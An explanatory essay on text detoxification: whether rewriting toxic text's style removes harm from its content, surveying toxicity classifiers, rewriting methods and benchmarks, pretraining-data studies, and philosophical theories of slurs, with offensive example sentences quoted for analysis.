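# Can harmful dispositions be separated from content by rewriting surface style?

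## What style, content and disposition mean here

Detoxification is the rewriting of toxic text as non-toxic text while keeping as much of its content as possible. Early researchers had social networks in mind, which could offer a user a cleaner version of a comment before the user posts it. Developers now also rewrite the training text of language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to write by predicting the next word in very large collections of existing writing. Some of that writing is abusive or dangerous. Deleting it would also delete useful knowledge, and rewriting looks like a way to keep the knowledge and lose the harm. How well that can work depends on where the harm sits, as two invented sentences show:

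> Fuck me, the damn bus was late again and I'm bloody soaked.

> Please don't worry about your grandmother's chest pain: older people do tend to exaggerate, and a good night's rest is all she needs.

The bus sentence contains three swear words but harms nobody. The grandmother sentence is gentle in tone, but a person who follows it may leave a heart attack untreated. It also relies on a stereotype about old people.

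Content is what a text says or asks, including its claims, requests and stance (the writer's attitude to the subject). The content of the bus sentence is that a bus was late and that the speaker is wet and cross about it. Style is how a text says it, through word choice, tone and sentence form, so far as these can vary while the content stays the same. That condition is hard to meet. Removing the swearing makes the speaker sound less cross, and crossness is part of stance, so even here the change in style slightly changes the content. In *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language*, Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that the notion of textual style is still vague, and use a working definition of style as whatever sets one collection of texts apart from text in general.

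A surface marker is a visible sign of toxicity, such as a swear word or an insult, that an editor can delete or replace. Implicit toxicity is harmful meaning without any such marker. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of some 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups, written by a language model. Half the statements are toxic, but 98.2% of the whole set contains no profanity or slur. One toxic example is the claim that a group was bred for sport and entertainment and little else. Classifiers rated it neutral, yet flagged a benign statement that child abuse, racism and sexism are wrong. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of toxic French, has a category close to the grandmother sentence, "deceptive benevolence", which covers hateful propositions put in polite or reasonable-sounding terms.

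### What a toxicity score measures

Text is toxic when people or classifiers label it rude, insulting, hateful or threatening, though definitions differ from study to study. The most common definition covers comments so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that they would probably drive other people out of the conversation. It comes from Perspective, a free scoring service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) adopted this definition in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, but warned that raters from different backgrounds will judge the same remark differently, and that the definition covers only one of the harms a language model can do, leaving out stereotypes, for example. By this definition the grandmother sentence is hardly toxic, because it wouldn't make anyone leave a discussion.

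A toxicity classifier is a program that learns from comments labelled by people and gives any new text a score between 0 and 1. Welbl and colleagues point out that the score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, so a text scoring 0.7 is no more severe than one scoring 0.5. The makers of Detoxify, an open-source classifier, give an example in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*. "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" insults no person but scores 99.7%, and removing the word "stupid" lowers the score to 0.05%.

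Even as a measure of confidence, the score can overstate the chance that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw set the scale on a sample in which half the texts were toxic, a far higher share than in any ordinary collection. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) examined 1.25 million news comments, of which crowd raters called 7.6% toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.7 means exactly a 70% chance of toxicity on the even sample, which is odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. If toxic and harmless comments otherwise look the same in both places, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 0.076/0.924 for the news comments. The result is odds of about 0.19 to 1, or a 16% chance that a news comment with that score is toxic.

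Classifiers also miss a lot of toxic text. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023) prompted GPT-3.5-turbo for implicitly toxic replies, and between 58% and 97% of these got past the classifiers tested, with Perspective missing the most. Results for harmless swearing are less uniform. Detoxify's makers say that profanity almost always earns a high score, whatever the author's intent. But *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested four hate-speech detectors on sentences much like the bus sentence, and they correctly classified 98% to 100% of them as non-hateful. A hate detector and a rudeness detector can reasonably give different results for the same sentence.

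Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and general-purpose language models are taking over the labelling. Their labels also depend on surface features. Yue and Vance found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku labels "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. A rewriter could therefore lower a text's toxicity score by changing its pronouns.

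Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, argue that toxicity belongs to the whole event, including the words, the audience, the setting and the norms in force, rather than to the text alone. An obscene message in Chinese, for example, does not upset a recipient who cannot read Chinese. This is a serious correction for moderators, but it matters less to someone rewriting training data, who can change only the words. Their account also covers only what one person writes and another reads, so it leaves open what a model does after training on the text.

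### Why cleaning the text need not clean the model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, slightly to make the correct token more likely. This produces a base model, which will continue almost any text in the way it began. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as requests paired with good replies.

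A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, including ones unlike its training data. A model can have a disposition without showing it, just as a glass is fragile even while it stands on a shelf. Unlike toxicity, which is a property of text, a disposition is a property of a model, and researchers can only infer it from samples of what the model writes. Welbl and colleagues, for example, gave a model the openings of passages, collected 25 short continuations of each, and counted how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

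They also tried filtering the training text. Their strictest filter discarded every document that Perspective scored above 0.05, which left 22% of the collection. On toxic openings, the model trained on the remainder still produced at least one toxic continuation 41% of the time, against 87% for the model trained on everything. The true gap may be wider or narrower, because they used Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the results, so whatever it misses in the text it will also miss in the model's output. Hartmann and colleagues criticise this practice across the field.

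Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, instead added text from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, to the pretraining data of small models. The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose, but they also formed a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made them easier to steer away from it. After steering, models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic output than models trained on none.

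*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. It compared base models trained only on safe text with base models also trained on rewritten harmful text and examples of refusal. The models trained only on safe text were the least safe under ordinary sampling. All these models are tiny by current standards, with between one and two billion parameters, and a larger one might behave differently. Still, nobody can infer a model's disposition from how clean its training data is.

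Gehman and colleagues found in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) that further pretraining on selected text made a model less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but prompts could still elicit it. They asked whether a language model can ever fully "forget" the toxic text it was trained on.

### Five kinds of rewriting

Researchers use "rewriting" for operations that change very different amounts of a text. The table shows five of them applied to the two sentences, ordered from least to most change in content.

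| Kind of rewriting | The bus sentence | The grandmother sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words | Oh dear, the silly bus was late again and I'm absolutely soaked. | No change: it has no word to replace. |
| Faithful paraphrase | I'm wet through and furious, because the bus turned up late yet again. | Your grandmother's chest pain is no cause for alarm. The elderly often overstate these things, and she'll be fine once she has slept. |
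| Change of register | Dear Sir or Madam, I am writing to report a further late arrival, which left me standing in the rain. | Chest pain in older adults: patients in this age group often overreport pain. Recommended care: one night's rest. |
| Recontextualization | Passengers sometimes swear when a bus is late. It lets off steam, though some bystanders find it rude. | Some families wait when an older relative has chest pain, because they believe that old people exaggerate. That is a stereotype, and waiting can kill. |
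| Correction of the answer | No change: it gives no advice to correct. | Please call an ambulance now. Chest pain at her age may be a heart attack. |

Replacing words is the most mechanical method. The simplest version deletes every word on a list of rude words. Dementieva and colleagues also built a subtler version. A simple classifier gives each word a toxicity weight, the program blanks out words above a threshold, and a language model fills the gaps with milder words of similar meaning. They note that deletion goes wrong when the sentence needs the rude word's meaning. Word replacement works almost completely on the bus sentence but not at all on the grandmother sentence.

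A faithful paraphrase rewords the whole text and aims to keep all of its meaning, including its stance. A better paraphrase of the grandmother sentence is therefore more likely to preserve the dangerous advice.

Register is the variety of language used in a particular situation, such as a news report, a forum argument or a recipe. Changing the register can change the content as well as the style, because each situation has its own requirements. A letter of complaint needs a grievance and a recipient, so rewriting the passenger's outburst as one turns it into a report to the bus company. The grandmother sentence arguably becomes more dangerous in a health leaflet, where the advice sounds official and reaches every reader with an elderly relative.

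Recontextualization rewrites harmful text so that it explains or warns about the harm. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite web pages this way, producing about 100 billion tokens. In one example, a bare catalogue page for a souvenir postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynchings were and why people did such things. The rewrite keeps the subject and adds a stance on it. A classifier may still label such text harmful. When Röttger and colleagues tested four detectors on sentences that quote hate to denounce it, three recognised only 16% to 33% of the sentences as harmless.

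Correcting the answer changes a text the most, because it keeps the question but replaces the advice. Maini and colleagues did something similar when they turned the worst pages in their collection into dialogues where one party makes a harmful request and the other politely declines and explains why.

The differences matter when someone trains a model on the rewritten text. If a model behaves better after training on recontextualized text, it may have learned from the added warnings, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a milder style would have been enough. A paraphrase tests style more cleanly, provided that it preserves the content.

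### Two questions and three views

Whether rewriting can separate harm from content is therefore two questions. The first is whether a rewriter can remove what made a text harmful and leave the rest of its content intact. The second is whether a model trained on the rewritten text lacks the harmful tendency or only its outward signs. Success on the first does not guarantee success on the second, which requires tests on the model itself.

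There are three competing views on these questions. The first is that toxicity is a removable style, with the harm mostly in words and tone, so a careful rewriter can remove it and leave the content sound. The second, which draws on philosophers' theories of slurs, is that contempt is part of a text's meaning, so a rewriter must either preserve it or change the content. The third is that a model learns from style and content together what kind of speaker produces such text, and may go on behaving like that speaker even after the swearing is removed.

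## The case that toxicity is a removable style

Detoxification researchers hold that an editor can remove the offence from many toxic messages and keep the information, much as most people can tell a story to friends in a pub and then repeat it to a magistrate without the swearing. They grant that this does not work for some messages, because the content itself is offensive.

There is good evidence that toxicity is a removable style. For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to rewrite toxic sentences without the toxicity, then had workers compare the versions. For more than 12,000 sentences, the checkers agreed that the rewrite kept the meaning and was no longer offensive. The rewriters made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average, though a change could cover several neighbouring words. This is about what one would expect if the offence sits in a few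 places. A small language model also learned much of the skill from 1,000 examples, at least by automatic scoring, which would be strange if every rewrite needed a fresh judgement about what the writer meant.

### Style transfer as a formal problem

Computer scientists use the name style transfer for rewriting a text in another style with its content intact. Let x be the original text, s its style and s′ the style wanted. The task is to find the text y that maximises

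p(y | x, s′)

while keeping the content of x. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer*, state the same task as three conditions: the style changes from toxic to neutral, as much of the content as possible survives, and the new text is fluent.

Bayes' rule brings out what the removable-style view assumes. If the style of y depends on y alone, whatever x was, then

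p(y | x, s′) ∝ p(y | x) × p(s′ | y)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is high for good paraphrases of x, and the second is high for anything in the target style. A developer can estimate them from different data, with one model for meaning and another for manners. But nothing in the formula guarantees that any text does well on both. Plenty of texts do for the sentence about the late bus. For a sentence whose whole point is an insult, the best available y may be a poor paraphrase, or still rude.

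The formula also leaves open what a style is. Researchers usually define toxic style as whatever distinguishes comments that people labelled toxic from comments that people labelled neutral. This definition needs no theory of style, but it covers more than the ordinary notion does. Logacheva and colleagues, for instance, count sentiment and even an author's political preferences as styles, though changing a restaurant review from praise to complaint changes its claim about the food. And if the toxic comments happen to mention immigrants more often than the neutral ones, then mentioning immigrants is part of the toxic style by this definition, and a rewriter may learn to remove it.

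### Editing words and steering paraphrasers

The earlier methods learn from two separate collections of text, one toxic and one non-toxic, without examples of the same sentence in both styles. In *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) sort these methods into two families, one that replaces toxic words in place and one that writes a new sentence under guidance.

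One method in the first family blanks out rude words and has a language model fill the gaps. CondBERT, a widely used English version, can change a comment's meaning in the process. Logacheva and colleagues ran several systems on a comment that the economies of Venezuela, Iraq and other countries were "still shit". Plain deletion left a sentence that breaks off after "still", while CondBERT filled the gap and wrote that the economies "still exist today".

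ParaGeDi, from 2021, belongs to the second family and follows the Bayes formula almost literally. It writes the new sentence one token at a time. At each step, a paraphrasing model gives every possible next token a probability based on the original sentence. A second model then adjusts these probabilities. This model is class-conditional, meaning it can write in a toxic or non-toxic mode on command, and comparing the two modes shows how toxic a given token would make the sentence.

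In an invented example, the paraphraser gives "idiot" a probability of 0.6 and "person" 0.3. The second model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.09 in toxic mode and 0.01 in non-toxic mode. It gives "person" 0.02 in toxic mode and 0.08 in non-toxic mode. If both modes were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the sentence is non-toxic is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1 with "idiot" and 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8 with "person". Multiplying these by the paraphraser's probabilities gives 0.06 for "idiot" and 0.24 for "person", so "person" is now four times as likely as "idiot".

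Because ParaGeDi rewrites the whole sentence, it can also lose the original meaning. It turned a comment that swore at someone and refused to do as told into "I'll do what you say".

MaRCo combines the two families. Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MARCO*, fine-tuned one language model, the expert, on a million non-toxic comments and another, the anti-expert, on 100,000 overtly toxic ones. The program hides each word of a sentence in turn and has both models predict it. This gives two probability distributions over the vocabulary, P⁺ from the expert and P⁻ from the anti-expert, and the program measures how far apart they are:

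d = ½ KL(P⁺‖P⁻) + ½ KL(P⁻‖P⁺), where KL(A‖B) = Σ A(w) log(A(w)/B(w))

The sum runs over all words w in the vocabulary, and d is zero when the two models agree. Words with an unusually high d for their sentence are the suspects, and the program masks them. A third, neutral model then rewrites the sentence with the original in view, while the other two push it towards polite words and away from toxic ones. At each position the probabilities come from

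softmax(z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻)

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the raw scores that the neutral model, the expert and the anti-expert assign to each word, α₁ and α₂ weight the expert and anti-expert scores, and softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities. Where the expert and anti-expert roughly agree, their combined effect is too small to change the output, so the original word stays.

MaRCo matters to the argument because it can change more than swear words. Hallinan and colleagues tested it on quotations from a blog about microaggressions, which are small and often unintended slights. It lowered their average Perspective toxicity score from 0.27 to 0.14. Across three datasets, human judges found MaRCo's version less toxic than CondBERT's about 2.2 times as often as the reverse. In one rewrite, MaRCo changed advice to talk "like a white person" to "like a good person".

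It is less clear that the content survived. Another rewrite turned a complaint about "so many black people around" into one about "so many people around". The new sentence is inoffensive, but the complaint is now about crowds instead of black people. Hallinan and colleagues concede that the toxic and non-toxic meanings of a text are hard to separate.

Bhan and colleagues make the underlying logic explicit. They treat detoxification as a search for the text z that is closest to x but falls on the other side of a toxicity classifier f:

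minimise c(x, z) subject to f(z) ≠ f(x)

where c measures how much has changed. The answer is the cheapest edit that flips the classifier, which is a good edit only if the classifier is good. In one of their illustrations the search replaces a swear word with "hell" and also replaces "you" with "they". Bhan and colleagues note that the result is no longer toxic but does not keep the content perfectly, and they add a further step to preserve more of it.

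### The attempt to split a model's representation

A more ambitious line of work tried to separate style from content inside the model. An encoder turns a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and a decoder turns the vector plus a style label back into a sentence. If the vector holds only the content, changing the label from "toxic" to "neutral" changes only the style. Dementieva and colleagues list such disentangled representations among the early approaches to detoxification.

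To remove style from the vector, researchers trained the encoder alongside an adversary, a classifier trained to predict the style from the vector. The encoder is rewarded when the adversary predicts the wrong style. Once the adversary does no better than chance, the vector appears to be free of style.

Adversarial training often failed to remove style from the encoder's vectors. In 2018 Elazar and Goldberg used it to hide writers' demographic traits. Their adversary's accuracy fell to about chance, but when they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors, that classifier recovered the traits well above chance. An adversary's failure therefore shows only that one classifier, at one point in training, could not detect the style. Lample and colleagues reported much the same for style transfer in 2019, and added that their models could change a text's style without separating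 it from the content.

A theoretical result closed off another hope, that a model might discover the split from raw text with no labels. Suppose that content and style are each a single number, c and s, drawn independently from the standard bell curve. Now define

a = (c + s)/√2 and b = (c − s)/√2

The numbers a and b are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. A model that describes every sentence by a and b therefore fits the text exactly as well as one that uses c and s, although a and b each mix content with style. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved that any set of independent factors has infinitely many such mixtures, and that unlabelled data provide no evidence for the original factors over the mixtures. Unsupervised disentanglement is therefore impossible without further assumptions about the model or the data.

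This doesn't rule out detoxification, since a toxicity label already provides information beyond the raw text. But someone has to specify which changes count as style, most directly by showing the model examples.

### Pairs written by people

A parallel dataset consists of pairs, each with a toxic sentence and a non-toxic version of it. Hardly any such pairs exist naturally, because people rarely post the same comment both with and without insults. Logacheva and colleagues therefore had to commission theirs. They took 7,000 toxic sentences each from Twitter, Reddit and a collection of comments released by Jigsaw.

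Crowd workers built the dataset in three tasks. In the first, they rewrote a sentence to remove its offensive tone but keep its meaning, or pressed a button for "I can't rewrite the text". In the second, workers compared the two versions and judged whether they meant the same. In the third, workers saw only the new version and judged whether it contained offences or swear words. Workers were paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks. The dataset has 12,610 English sentences, each with one to three accepted rewrites, and cost a little over $800. In a typical pair, "so why would anyone believe this moron?" becomes "so why would anyone believe this person?"

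The team then fine-tuned BART, a small language model, on the pairs. Six researchers judged its output on 200 test sentences and found that 76% of the rewrites were non-toxic, faithful and fluent, compared with 37% for ParaGeDi, 21% for plain deletion and 15% for CondBERT. ParaGeDi removed the toxicity more often than the new model, in 93% of cases against 83%, but the judges found that only 41.5% of its rewrites preserved the meaning, against 92.5% of the new model's. The older methods had learned what to remove, but the pairs also taught a model what to keep, which explains why the field turned to parallel data.

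On the Venezuela comment, the new model wrote that the economies "are still bad", which is what the commenter meant. The test favored the model, though, because the team had removed any sentence that nobody could detoxify. The pairs also reflect the workers' habits, not just their skill. Some workers replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms, as if the subject itself were improper.

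### One score for three goals

Human judges are expensive, so most comparisons rely on an automatic joint score. For each rewrite, a program multiplies three numbers: style accuracy (1 if a classifier finds the text non-toxic, otherwise 0), similarity to the original (usually between 0 and 1), and fluency (1 or 0). The joint score J is the average of these products over all n test sentences:

J = (1/n) Σ style × similarity × fluency

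The table shows four possible rewrites of the bus sentence, with invented scores.

| Output | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unchanged copy | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| me, the bus was late again and I'm soaked. | 1 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| The bus was late again and I'm soaked. | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |
| The weather is mild today. | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

A system that produced these four outputs would score (0 + 0 + 0.85 + 0.10)/4, or about 0.24. Because the component scores for each output are multiplied, a system can't make up for failing on one component by doing well on the others. If they were averaged instead, the unchanged copy would score two-thirds.

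The similarity term compares the rewrite with the whole original, including the toxic part, so removing the toxicity thoroughly lowers the similarity score. In the data of Logacheva and colleagues, the rewrites by people have an average similarity of 0.77 and a joint score of 0.66, while the fine-tuned BART stays closer to the toxic originals, at 0.86, and scores 0.68. The automatic joint score also barely correlated with the six researchers' ratings across the systems they judged. CondBERT scored 0.62 automatically, but its rewrites satisfied the judges only 15% of the time. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2026), a benchmark in nine languages, reports newer measures that agree with human judgement considerably more than the older ones did.

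### Reinforcement learning and recent results

Recent systems train on the score more or less directly. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, began with two general-purpose language models of seven and eight billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each on a fifth of the ParaDetox pairs, after throwing out pairs whose two halves differed too much in meaning. Then they switched to reinforcement learning, which needs no further human rewrites. For each toxic sentence x the model writes several candidates, and each candidate y earns a reward:

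R = λ × NonToxic(y) + Sim(x, y)

NonToxic is a classifier's probability that y is harmless, Sim measures y's similarity to the original, and λ sets the balance between them. The program compares each candidate's reward with the average for the same sentence. It then makes above-average candidates more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version.

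The better of the two models reached a joint score of 0.696, against 0.678 for the original ParaDetox model and 0.654 for the human rewrites. It also beat ordinary fine-tuning when tested on sentences from other datasets, so it had learned more than the quirks of one dataset. But its training reward includes two of the score's three components, so training would tend to raise the score, and outscoring people is little evidence that readers would prefer the model's rewrites. Some of the human examples are also weak. In one that Yu and colleagues put in a prompt, an accusation that the Catholic church welcomes serial rapists more readily than married homosexuals becomes "The church is full of unrighteous people". Yu and colleagues add that their models handle implicit toxicity poorly, mainly because the training data contain so little of it.

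The broadest recent comparison comes from PAN, an annual series of text-analysis competitions. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, report results for 15 languages, nine of which had parallel training data. They scored the entries twice, once with an updated automatic joint score and once with a language model they had trained on human ratings to judge meaning and toxicity. The table gives averages for the nine languages.

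| System | Automatic score | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.854 | 0.822 |
| MetaDetox, best entry under the judge | 0.685 | 0.812 |
| mT0, fine-tuned for detoxification | 0.675 | 0.768 |
| GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 0.637 | 0.715 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.536 | 0.558 |
| Unchanged copy | 0.475 | 0.432 |

One other entry matched MetaDetox's automatic score of 0.685. The mT0 model had won the automatic ranking the year before (Rykov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2024, *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox*), so the top automatic score rose by about 0.01 in a year.

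An unchanged copy now earns almost half marks because the updated score grades toxicity on a scale. A more useful measure is therefore how much of the gap between an unchanged copy and a human rewrite a system closes. How close machines come to human editors depends heavily on the scoring method. On the automatic score, MetaDetox closes (0.685 − 0.475)/(0.854 − 0.475), or 55%, of the gap. Under the judge, it closes 97%, and in English it beats the human rewrites. Part of the difference arises because the automatic score compares each output with the human rewrite, so the human rewrites are matched against themselves.

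PAN dropped detoxification in 2026, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), but work on single languages continues. In *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026) built a rewriter for Tatar that scores 0.695 on the PAN test sentences, compared with 0.825 for people. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.562 and GPT-5 Chat 0.539, both lower than a program that deletes words on a list, which scored 0.579 because it left more of each sentence unchanged. Alimova and colleagues then tested 701 new sentences, 43% of which were only moderately toxic, mostly through indirect offence. On these, Claude scored 0.660 and the deletion program 0.585. Deletion seems competitive mainly on tests with many explicitly toxic words.

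### How much of the success is in the definition

All these results depend on what the judges count as non-toxic. In 2023, Dementieva and colleagues told their raters that a toxic sentence is one with open aggression or swear words, and that "we allow covert aggression and sarcasm". The test for content was also lenient, since raters were told to accept changes in meaning that detoxification makes inevitable, such as "idiot" becoming "person".

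Under these rules, the best English model passed every test on 90% of 50 sampled sentences. But calling someone an idiot makes a crude claim about them, and replacing "idiot" with "person" removes that claim. By accepting the swap as faithful, the guidelines assume that the insult was style. They also count the grandmother sentence as non-toxic, so a rewriter could return it unchanged, dangerous advice included, and earn a joint score close to 1.

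The annotation rules for *MuTox* (2024), a multilingual dataset of toxic speech recordings, exclude obscenity that isn't aimed at people, such as "school sucks!". The bus sentence therefore isn't toxic under these rules, though it is under the 2023 guidelines. Welbl and colleagues admitted that their own instructions left it unclear whether sarcasm or discriminatory political opinions counted as toxic.

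The choice of test sentences narrows the task further. For the Hebrew part of PAN 2025, the compilers kept only comments that a language model had labelled explicitly rather than implicitly offensive. The compiler of the Japanese part started from a list of inappropriate words. For French, a language model screened out sentences it classified as impossible to detoxify, including about half of the most toxic ones from one source. The collection for Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, is less restricted because it also drew on posts labelled covertly aggressive. But a high score on most of these tests mainly shows that a system can remove open rudeness.

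Defenders can reply that this is a good goal. A forum may want its members to argue without abuse, but not need to change their opinions. There is a principled reason to leave sarcasm and veiled hostility alone, because an editor that removed them would be censoring views. Dementieva and colleagues are wary of rewriting people's comments automatically for much the same reason, and would rather have software suggest a milder version that the writer can ignore. For many messages, the milder version does keep the point. In a language model's check of the 600 French rewrites from PAN 2025, only 3.3% were marked as losing some content, and another 24.3% as losing emotional intensity. Losing intensity is a loss of stance, but a writer who accepts the suggestion has presumably agreed to it.

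The reply holds as long as the goal is described as removing vulgarity. That is possible, useful and fairly easy to check, and the experiments support the removable-style view that far. They give it much less support for veiled contempt or bad advice, which most of the tests leave out. Someone cleaning training data also has no writer to consult, and usually wants to remove the harm as well as the rudeness. For that purpose, a successful rewrite can even make things worse. Yu and colleagues warn that detoxification tools could hide harmful intent from moderators. The same could happen in training data, where a hostile claim without its swear words may pass a filter that would have caught the original.

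## The case that toxicity is part of what is said

Philosophers of language have argued for more than a century over whether an insulting word adds anything to what a sentence says, lately mostly about slurs, which are words that insult people as members of a group, such as a race, a religion or a nationality. Slurs make a good test because most have a neutral counterpart that picks out the same people. "Limey", for example, is an old slur for the English, so an editor can swap one word:

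> The new lodger is a Limey.

> The new lodger is English.

This looks like the easiest detoxification imaginable, but theories of slurs disagree about what, if anything, it leaves out.

### Colouring and expressive meaning

In *On Sense and Reference* (1892), the German logician Frege distinguished a word's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. Words can also differ in "colouring and shading", the feelings and images they stir up in a hearer. Frege thought these were subjective, and that a good translation should differ from the original only in these.

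Frege (1918), in *Der Gedanke*, gave the example of four German words for a horse, *Pferd*, *Ross*, *Gaul* and *Mähre* (roughly "horse", "steed", "nag" and "jade"). Choosing one over another does not change the thought, by which he meant the part of a sentence's meaning that can be true or false. By the same reasoning, both sentences about the lodger express one thought, which is true if the lodger is English, and they differ only in colouring.

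Frege observed that the content of a sentence often goes beyond the thought it expresses, and that whether a difference in colouring matters depends on one's purpose. A logician can ignore the difference between "horse" and "nag", but a translator of poems has to attend to it, and Frege believed that such words make a perfect translation almost always impossible. Like the translator, someone cleaning training text has to attend to colouring, because they want to change the attitude it conveys.

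This account's weak point is its claim that colouring is subjective. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* explains that a slur insults its targets whatever the speaker feels. A man who sincerely says he loves Limeys has still used a slur. The contempt must therefore come from something speakers share, such as the conventions of their language or the rules of their society.

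The linguist Potts, in *The expressive dimension*, located it in the language, as a second kind of meaning alongside description. A descriptive word helps to say how things are. An expressive word, such as "damn" or "bastard", changes the emotional state of the conversation as soon as someone utters it. Potts models that state with triples of the form

⟨a, I, b⟩

where a is the person with the feeling, b is its object, and I is an interval on a scale from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly). The full interval from −1 to 1 stands for no particular feeling. If Sue says that her bastard of a landlord has raised the rent, her interval for the landlord might shrink to between −0.8 and −0.4. Whether he raised the rent is a separate matter, and her statement about it is true or false regardless.

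Potts also noticed that speakers struggle to say what expressive words mean and are never quite satisfied with a descriptive paraphrase. In *Expressives, Majoratives, and Ineffability*, Mildenberger gives the example "John is a damn bad lawyer", for which "John is a very bad lawyer" is an inadequate paraphrase. If Potts is right, an editor can delete the swearing from the sentence about the late bus, or report the anger with a word such as "furious", but no calm sentence can express what the swearing expressed.

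*Descriptive ineffability reconsidered* disputes the explanation. It argues that the difficulty of paraphrasing often depends on how well people can put meanings into other words, a skill they acquire over a lifetime, rather than on a special type of meaning. If so, a well-practised rewriter might succeed where most speakers give up, and a failed paraphrase is weak evidence that no good one exists.

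### Contempt as a claim, a perspective or a broken rule

Since 2008, the philosopher Christopher Hom has argued that using a slur for someone makes a claim about them, much as calling them a thief does. On his view, "Limey" means roughly someone who deserves bad treatment for certain supposed faults, and who has those faults because they are English. Speakers need not have all this in mind. In *Inflammatory Content*, Hom (2025) compares them to people who use the word "water" competently without knowing any chemistry. Since nobody deserves bad treatment for being English, the claim is false of everyone, and strictly speaking there are no Limeys. If so, replacing "Limey" with "English person" turns a false sentence into one that may well be true, so it can't be a faithful paraphrase.

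Hom supports this view with a puzzle. "The English are English" is trivially true. If the slur "Limeys" meant the same as its neutral counterpart, "English", then "The English are Limeys" would be just as trivially true, and a bigot who said it would be stating a necessary truth.

Anderson and Lepore's *Slurring Words* (2011) raises the main objection. If contempt were part of what a sentence claims, a speaker could reject the contempt by denying the sentence. Yet "The new lodger is not a Limey" still insults the English, and so does "If he's a Limey, so is his brother". Hom replies that even a denial makes listeners sort people by a vile category and suggests that the speaker finds the category appropriate. On his account, the content causes offence even when nobody asserts it.

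Anderson and Lepore conclude instead that slurs offend because they are banned, not because of their content. People, usually a slur's targets, ban the word, and anyone who breaks the ban offends those who respect it. This explains why a slur can offend even inside quotation marks, and why newsreaders say "the N-word" even when nobody could mistake their quotation for an insult. A word can also be banned without changing its meaning. African Americans once used "colored" of themselves, and it became offensive because of its history and their wish to choose their own name. If this theory is right, replacing a slur with a neutral word removes the whole offence and leaves the content unchanged.

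That is the purest form of the removable-style view, but Anderson and Lepore apply it only to slurs. They describe "Jim is one of those inferior Latinos" as offensive because of its content, although it contains no slur. So even on their theory, a text with no banned words may still be harmful.

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp takes a position between these two. *Slurring Perspectives* (Camp, 2013) argues that a slur presents its content from a perspective that is hard to dislodge, even though it is what an unprejudiced listener most wants to resist. The perspective is a whole way of thinking about a group, which treats its members as all alike and keeps them at a distance. In later work, Camp argues that a speaker who uses a slur both places someone in a group and endorses the perspective. If a bigot uses a slur to report that 26 Jewish people are inside a burning building, a listener can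 take in the number and the danger without sharing the contempt. She also doubts that a ban on slurs explains why they offend. Ill-timed swearing may embarrass bystanders, but it does not make them feel complicit, as an unchallenged slur can.

The table sets out what each theory predicts for the lodger.

| Theory | What "Limey" adds to "English" | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring | Feelings and images that vary between hearers | Keeps the thought, loses the colouring |
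| Expressive meaning | A display of feeling with no exact paraphrase | Keeps the description, loses the feeling |
| Claim | A false claim about what the English deserve | Makes a different claim |
| Perspective | Endorsement of a way of thinking about the English | Keeps the fact, drops the endorsement |
| Prohibition | The breach of a ban | Removes the offence, loses nothing |

So all five theories predict that the swap makes this sentence less offensive. If content includes the writer's stance, only the prohibition theory predicts that the content survives whole. The perspective theory adds a warning, because a way of thinking can outlast the word that signalled it:

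> He's a Limey, so count the spoons.

> He's English, so count the spoons.

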